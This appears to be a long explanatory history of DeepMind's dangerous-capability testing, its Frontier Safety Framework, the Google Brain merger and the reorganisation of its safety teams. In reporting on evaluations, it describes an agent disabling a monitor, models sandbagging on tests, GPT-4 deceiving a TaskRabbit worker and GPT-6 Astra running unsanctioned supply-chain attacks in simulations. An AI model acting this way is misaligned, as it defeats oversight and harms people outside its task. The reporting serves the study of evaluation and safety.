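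After release, a user finds a way of phrasing requests that restores some of the model's hacking ability. The developer detects this through monitoring, restricts access, and designs a new test. If the developer later connects the model to a new tool, it tests the two together before launch.

Throughout, the developer reports important results to regulators, other developers and the scientific community. It also guards against threats from outsiders, its own staff and the model itself. It isolates the model from other systems, controls its network access, requires two people to authorise any infrastructure change, and prepares to disable the model quickly.

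Shevlane and colleagues add that a developer may need to test a highly capable model before its own engineers use it, because a coding assistant could plant flaws in the company's software. OpenAI describes such a check for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, in which an alignment evaluation can block internal use.

### From Make-me-say to a test suite

In early 2023, few tests for dangerous capabilities existed. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had examined whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks and buy certain chemicals. At DeepMind, Phuong led work on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model talks to a person who doesn't know its aim and tries to get them to say a word chosen in advance. The outcome is harmless and easy to score,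 but to succeed the model has to influence someone while hiding its purpose.

These methods were still immature. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) said that good tests should work consistently across models and that a result should strongly indicate that a model has the capability. It said that evaluations at the time lacked many such features.

A year later Google DeepMind had a suite of tests, which Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, described in a July talk:

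- In cybersecurity tests, an AI agent tries to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, which people normally use to practise hacking.
- In persuasion tests, a model talks to human participants and tries to build rapport, manipulate them covertly, sustain a lie, or argue them into acting against their own interests.
- In self-proliferation tests, an agent tries to support itself, for instance by building a product people would pay for.
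- In self-reasoning tests, an agent has to work out facts about its own situation. One task is to write an email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words, so the agent must discover the monitor and disable it.

The company also tested whether agents could carry out simple machine-learning research.

Between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two or three months apart, scores rose by about 20% on most tests and 10% on some persuasion measures. The team then deliberately tried to get better performance from the models and gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks. But Phuong said that none of the tests was hard enough that passing it would justify drastic action. The tests could give some reassurance when a model scored low, but they could not establish that a model was dangerous.

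Researchers also can't tell from a plain pass or fail when a failing model will start to pass, so Phuong's team estimated how many bits of help an agent needed to finish a task. Someone who picks the best of eight options for the agent supplies at most three bits, because three yes-or-no choices distinguish eight options. If the number of bits needed falls steadily from one model to the next, researchers can project when it will reach zero. In a separate exercise in late 2023, experienced forecasters expected models to reach some critical capability levels by 2025 or 2027.

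### What the tests can miss

Shevlane and colleagues list six limitations of model evaluation. One is that some properties are hard to find. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. The 30% that Phuong's team gained through extra effort is further evidence that a first test can understate ability. A deceptively aligned model could also hide a capability or a harmful inclination on purpose. Testing for this has since become routine, and the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms.

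Another limitation is that some capabilities emerge only above a certain scale, so forecasts based on smaller models miss them. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw something similar in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run and without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI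 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure alone would have given little warning. Tests with several levels of difficulty show a less sudden change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. The 2023 paper had recommended a wide range of difficulty so that developers could follow a capability as it approached a dangerous level.

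Testers may also fail to imagine every route to disaster. Zero Energy partly addresses this, because the institute planted no deliberate way in and the models found their own. But someone still had to decide to test attacks on company networks. Tests also can't capture everything outside the model, such as how well society can defend itself. In the Zero Energy runs, no security team was watching, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start, so the results don't show how the public version would perform against a defended company.

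The fifth limitation, the shortage of outside evaluators, has eased most. The institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. More testing does not remove the last limitation, that people may trust the results too much and release a risky model because it passed.

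### When testing causes harm

Shevlane and colleagues also identify four ways the tests themselves could cause harm. First, they can spread the capabilities they measure. Someone could train a model on the test questions or copy the techniques testers use to bring out hidden abilities. Governments and criminals can learn from a result alone that a new kind of attack is possible. Deliberately training a dangerous model for research could resemble gain-of-function work in virology, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

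Sharing results could also increase competition. A developer that learns a rival's model is ahead may cut its own safety testing to catch up. The paper suggests that developers tell one another promptly about alignment problems, but report capabilities only when a model crosses a high threshold, and withhold most details until release. This protects commercial secrets but delays information that regulators might want.

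The third hazard is that developers train models to pass the tests. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests, and recommend keeping some tests private. Even discarding every training method that produces failing models could, over time, favour methods that produce deceptive ones. The same problem affects tests of safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much safer this makes Astra depends on how closely the test resembles the attacks Astra met in training. OpenAI also runs internal and external searches for new jailbreaks, which are a better check.

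Finally, a test can hurt people directly. In the GPT-4 test, the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The paper warned that, in an extreme case, a badly managed test of self-proliferation could let a model actually proliferate. More serious incidents had occurred by 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to several cases in which AI systems, instructed only to complete a cybersecurity test, attacked real targets outside it.

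To study this behaviour safely, the institute simulated the entire environment with other language models. It turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks, to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt. The model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, and the institute found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks than in two earlier OpenAI models. This is an alignment evaluation in the 2023 sense, because it measures what a model tends to do with an ability. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, since a model might recognize the simulation.

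### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Under the 2023 plan, each company would decide which results should trigger which action. Google DeepMind gave its first answer on May 17, 2024, in version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model that reaches one of these levels could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. In version 2.0, released in February 2025, the company recommended how strongly to protect model weights at each level (Google DeepMind, 2025). By November 2025, after a third version, the framework also covered harmful manipulation and included an exploratory approach to misalignment (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025).

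The current version, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has these critical levels, with security recommendations that follow a scale devised by the research organisation RAND:

| Area | Critical level | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
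| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | 4 |

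Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels. One applies when a model has enough situational awareness and skill at evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Political strategy and long-horizon planning, both on the 2023 list, do not have their own levels.

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give warning before a model reaches that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

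The framework and the 2023 paper differ most on training. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that the first line of defence is not to train a model dangerous enough to pose extreme risk, and that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a training run. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a model at a critical level needs acceptable safeguards before public release and, if the level concerns AI research, before risky internal use too. To continue developing the model, Google only has to judge that its weights are secure enough or that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

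### Voluntary rules and their critics

Twelve developers have published such policies since the first pilot in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. In most cases, however, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it has passed the tests. An analysis of the current version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but objects that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

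Outsiders also find it hard to check a company's findings, because they seldom have access to a model without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) partly got around this by asking models multiple-choice chemistry questions that revealed relevant knowledge but were harmless enough for the models to answer. It then measured how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A company that publishes just one of these figures conceals either how dangerous the underlying model is or how well its safeguards work.

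The developers reply that the science is young and that no company can make the world safe on its own. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments involve subjective judgement, and argues that its precautions will protect society only if every relevant organisation provides similar protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is trying to develop common standards. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an emerging consensus among members on the main thresholds for cyber risk.

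Google's argument has some merit, since attackers can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. But its framework also lets the company cite other models' weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own, arguing that one more such model adds little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. The 2023 paper had proposed that governments remedy this by requiring external audits of highly capable models and of the developers' own risk assessments.

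## Hassabis's call for caution and the merger with Google Brain

No government required the outside audits that the 2023 evaluation paper proposed, so DeepMind's own leaders decided what to publish and release. The chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained his approach in a TIME profile, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, published on January 12, 2023, the same day as Tracr.

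### A warning from before ChatGPT

Hassabis told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He was referring to an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release technology first and fix problems later. According to TIME, this culture helped Facebook reach 3 billion users but left it unprepared for disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide. Hassabis saw AI developers repeating the mistake with something more powerful. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilization. He compared people in the field to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and urged competitors to take more care.

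Hassabis gave the warning before ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, put his own company under pressure to hurry. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before the chatbot's release. The profile also discusses ChatGPT, so a reader in January could easily have taken the warning as a response to it.

### Chinchilla and Sparrow

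DeepMind had already helped other developers move faster. In early 2022 it published Chinchilla, a study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing to train a language model. Developers had been building larger and larger models without giving them much more text to learn from. The researchers found that a smaller model trained on more text performs better for the same amount of computing, and that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their demonstration model outperformed Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text.

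Any laboratory could use this result to get a more capable model from the chips it already had. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might release more powerful models without firm safeguards. DeepMind went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know". This would justify publication if most serious competitors already knew, but much less so if only one or two did. Google's later Frontier Safety Framework allows a similar argument about releasing models.

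DeepMind was slower with Sparrow, its research chatbot. Hassabis said the company was considering a "private beta", a trial with selected users, some time in 2023. It first wanted to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Google later shelved Sparrow, according to aibookreview's review in *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

Hassabis also suggested that open publication might have to end, because some people read the field's research without contributing to it. He included nation states among these "freeloaders" but declined to name any. Google's other laboratory soon changed its publication policy for a more commercial reason. In February, Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, told researchers to hold off sharing their work, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Dean said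 OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Because secrecy could serve both safety and competition, it is hard to tell which was the main reason for withholding a paper. DeepMind's safety researchers still published Tracr in January and the strategy slides in March.

### The ethics bodies and the talks on independence

When Hassabis sold DeepMind in 2014, he turned down a higher offer from Facebook, partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines. Press reports at the time said Google had also agreed to an independent ethics board. In *Book Review*, another review of Mallaby's book, millicosm writes that Hassabis negotiated an oversight committee and invited Elon Musk, an early investor, to join it. The committee held a tense meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival, and the reviewer calls the oversight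 plan "a complete failure". Hassabis told TIME he could not confirm or deny that the ethics board existed because it was "all confidential", but said DeepMind's ethics structure had since "evolved".

DeepMind's founders then suggested giving the company the same legal structure as a nonprofit, so that no single corporation would control the powerful AI it hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to The Verge Today, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications, according to Fudzilla (2021). Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, sat on that board, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was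 about to join.

DeepMind had a separate internal board, the Institutional Review Committee, which Ibrahim chaired. It met regularly and had members from all areas of the company. If the members disagreed, DeepMind's executive leaders made the final decision, so the committee could prompt those leaders to reconsider but could not overrule them.

Neither company had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to stop Alphabet from using its AI for surveillance or weapons, uses that DeepMind's published red lines ruled out. TIME asked Ibrahim what would happen if the two companies' leaders disagreed or Alphabet crossed a red line. "We haven't had that issue yet," she said.

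The profile's main outside sceptic was Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Hassabis had said that the wealth from AGI should benefit as many people as possible, and liked the idea of universal basic income. Marx objected that corporations such as Alphabet have to maximize value for shareholders and have no interest in redistributing wealth. Marx also said that society lacks the political will to redistribute it, and that a new technology will not create that will. Marx was talking about economics, but the objection also applies to safety, because Hassabis's good intentions could not determine what Alphabet would do if caution became expensive.

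### The pressure from ChatGPT

Caution soon became a commercial risk. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, writes that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch because it feared for its search business.

Hassabis discussed the situation with the Swiss newspaper NZZ at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the interview, published on February 6 as *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), he said the public's enthusiasm had surprised him. Google and DeepMind had similar systems but had not released them. He still saw serious problems. Mistakes do not matter much in a chatbot meant for entertainment, he said, but they do in one that gives medical advice. Nobody can test a learning system completely, so a zero error rate would be very hard to achieve.

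Hassabis did not say what error rate would be low enough. He found it inelegant that the best results came from just adding computing power and data, but said his company would build on the same method. The company was deciding what its product must be able to do before release, and might start with a beta version. He was now considering how soon Google could offer a chatbot as well as whether it was ready.

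Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, that month, and Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* puts the resulting fall in Alphabet's market value at $100 billion. From 2023, Alphabet also counted DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact. According to Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alphabet explained that its other businesses were now using DeepMind's technology.

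By late March the two laboratories were building a model together. The news site The Information reported that Google Brain's engineers had joined DeepMind's in a project called Gemini, which had begun in recent weeks after Bard's poor start. DNA India quotes the report as saying that OpenAI's success had "forced" the teams to overcome years of intense rivalry. According to Ynetnews' *AI wars*, their past disagreements had mostly concerned ethical oversight, but neither on its own could easily find enough computing power to match OpenAI. The Decoder's *Gemini* adds that the laboratories planned a model with a trillion parameters and were using tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips.

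On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. DeepMind researchers signed it, including Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute. Hassabis has since rejected a pause, saying in an interview with WIRED's Steven Levy some time after the merger that AI systems did not warrant one, according to Windows Central. His earlier warning to TIME was about how carefully companies proceed, which is compatible with opposing a halt.

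### The announcement of April 20

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the merger on April 20. In his message to staff, published with Hassabis's in *Google DeepMind*, he wrote that one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

| Person | Came from | New role |
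|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Google Research | Chief Scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | DeepMind | Leader of the new Scientific Board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Google Brain | Member of the research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Google Research | Vice president of product, on Hassabis's leadership team |
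| James Manyika | Google's Technology and Society group | Head of Google Research |

Pichai called Dean's new position "elevated". Dean would lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. But two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain according to AI Business' *Google Moves to Consolidate AI Brainpower*, now reported to a DeepMind executive. DeepMind's people now had more authority over research than Google Brain's, while the new head of product came from Google.

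In his own letter, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis wrote that building general AI safely and responsibly means solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time. "For that, we need to work with greater speed," he continued, and he also called for closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. He had presented speed as a danger in January, but now he presented it as a means to build AI safely, without explaining how a company should act when speed and safety conflict.

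In the letter, Hassabis does not mention the alignment team, the Institutional Review Committee or any test that a model must pass before release. The only new oversight body is the Scientific Board, which would oversee the unit's research progress and direction. The letter was too short to cover every team, and the safety researchers kept working, but Hassabis did mention products. Google's research on responsible AI stayed outside the new unit, in Google Research. The day before the announcement, Bloomberg had reported complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

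### Whether Google imposed the merger

In his letter to staff on the day of the merger, Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had built "a fantastic partnership" while coordinating their work over recent months. His account makes the merger look less like something Google forced on DeepMind after the failed talks on independence. He had good reason to sound positive that day, but the March reports about Gemini independently confirm that the laboratories were already cooperating.

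Later accounts describe Pichai as leading the merger. That August, The Information called it an "unusual step" by Pichai to combine teams with distinct cultures and code, as quoted in Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI*. The review by aibookreview also says Pichai drove the merger, with Hassabis in charge of the combined organization. Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked their tanks on the lawn" and that it was "wartime". He also said it was difficult to move from science to engineering and from research to products.

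Hassabis therefore seems to have shared Pichai's reason for the merger, and he gained control of his old rival's researchers. But DeepMind gave up much of its remaining independence from Google, and no known agreement would have allowed it to refuse. Two weeks later, Hassabis suggested that AI with human-level intelligence could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). If he was right, Google had decided who would control such a system only a few years before it might exist.

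### Safety teams and review bodies after the merger

The alignment researchers stayed in the merged company. In April 2024, Google moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people developing the models, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. It had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group.

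In August 2026 Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Some members feared they would lose independence and access to the Gemini developers' work. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

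Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that uniting the responsibility teams would strengthen their influence on models and products. But Google had also cited access, the staff's concern, to justify the 2024 move. 0dev's *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a brief news digest, adds that the team will keep access to DeepMind's computing resources and that other safety teams will remain in the laboratory.

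Google itself still decides whether to stop a launch. In February 2026 it said that every AI launch undergoes expert review. That July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards. King said no model had yet reached one, so the promise had not yet prevented a release.

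Ibrahim said in 2023 that no conflict over the red lines on military use had arisen, but Google later dropped them. In February 2025 it removed its public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Nolan, and DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition. Alex Turner, a member of Google DeepMind's safety team whose theorems on power-seeking Krakovna and Kramar had extended, resigned over the deal in June. He had first campaigned against Google's sale of cloud services to US homeland security agencies, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

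### Hassabis on speed and caution in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis defended the change to Perrigo in April 2025. He said he had not compromised, because the world had become more dangerous and democracies needed help with areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He also pointed out that anyone could already use capable open models for any purpose. He had used the same reasoning for Chinchilla, that holding back achieves less when others have the same technology.

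Hassabis's view of the dangers of AI remained close to his 2022 position. In February 2025 he told Axios that AI becomes harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In the April interview he named two main risks, misuse by hostile people or states and loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. He thought nobody yet knew enough to quantify the second, and wanted researchers to deal with it before such systems arrived. When Perrigo asked about automating AI research, however, Hassabis said that coding assistants were getting good and that Google was "pushing hard on that".

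Hassabis increasingly looked to governments to resolve this tension, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In 2025 he called for international standards for building and deploying AI. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body for the most advanced AI companies, similar to FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms. Such a body could hold competitors to the caution he had asked of them in 2022.

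On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In a message to staff, published with one from Pichai in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, no one replaced Hassabis as chief executive, and Dean left to start a company. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing more of its independence. A Google spokesperson disagreed and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis still advises on models and research, but Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, with instructions from Pichai to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose".
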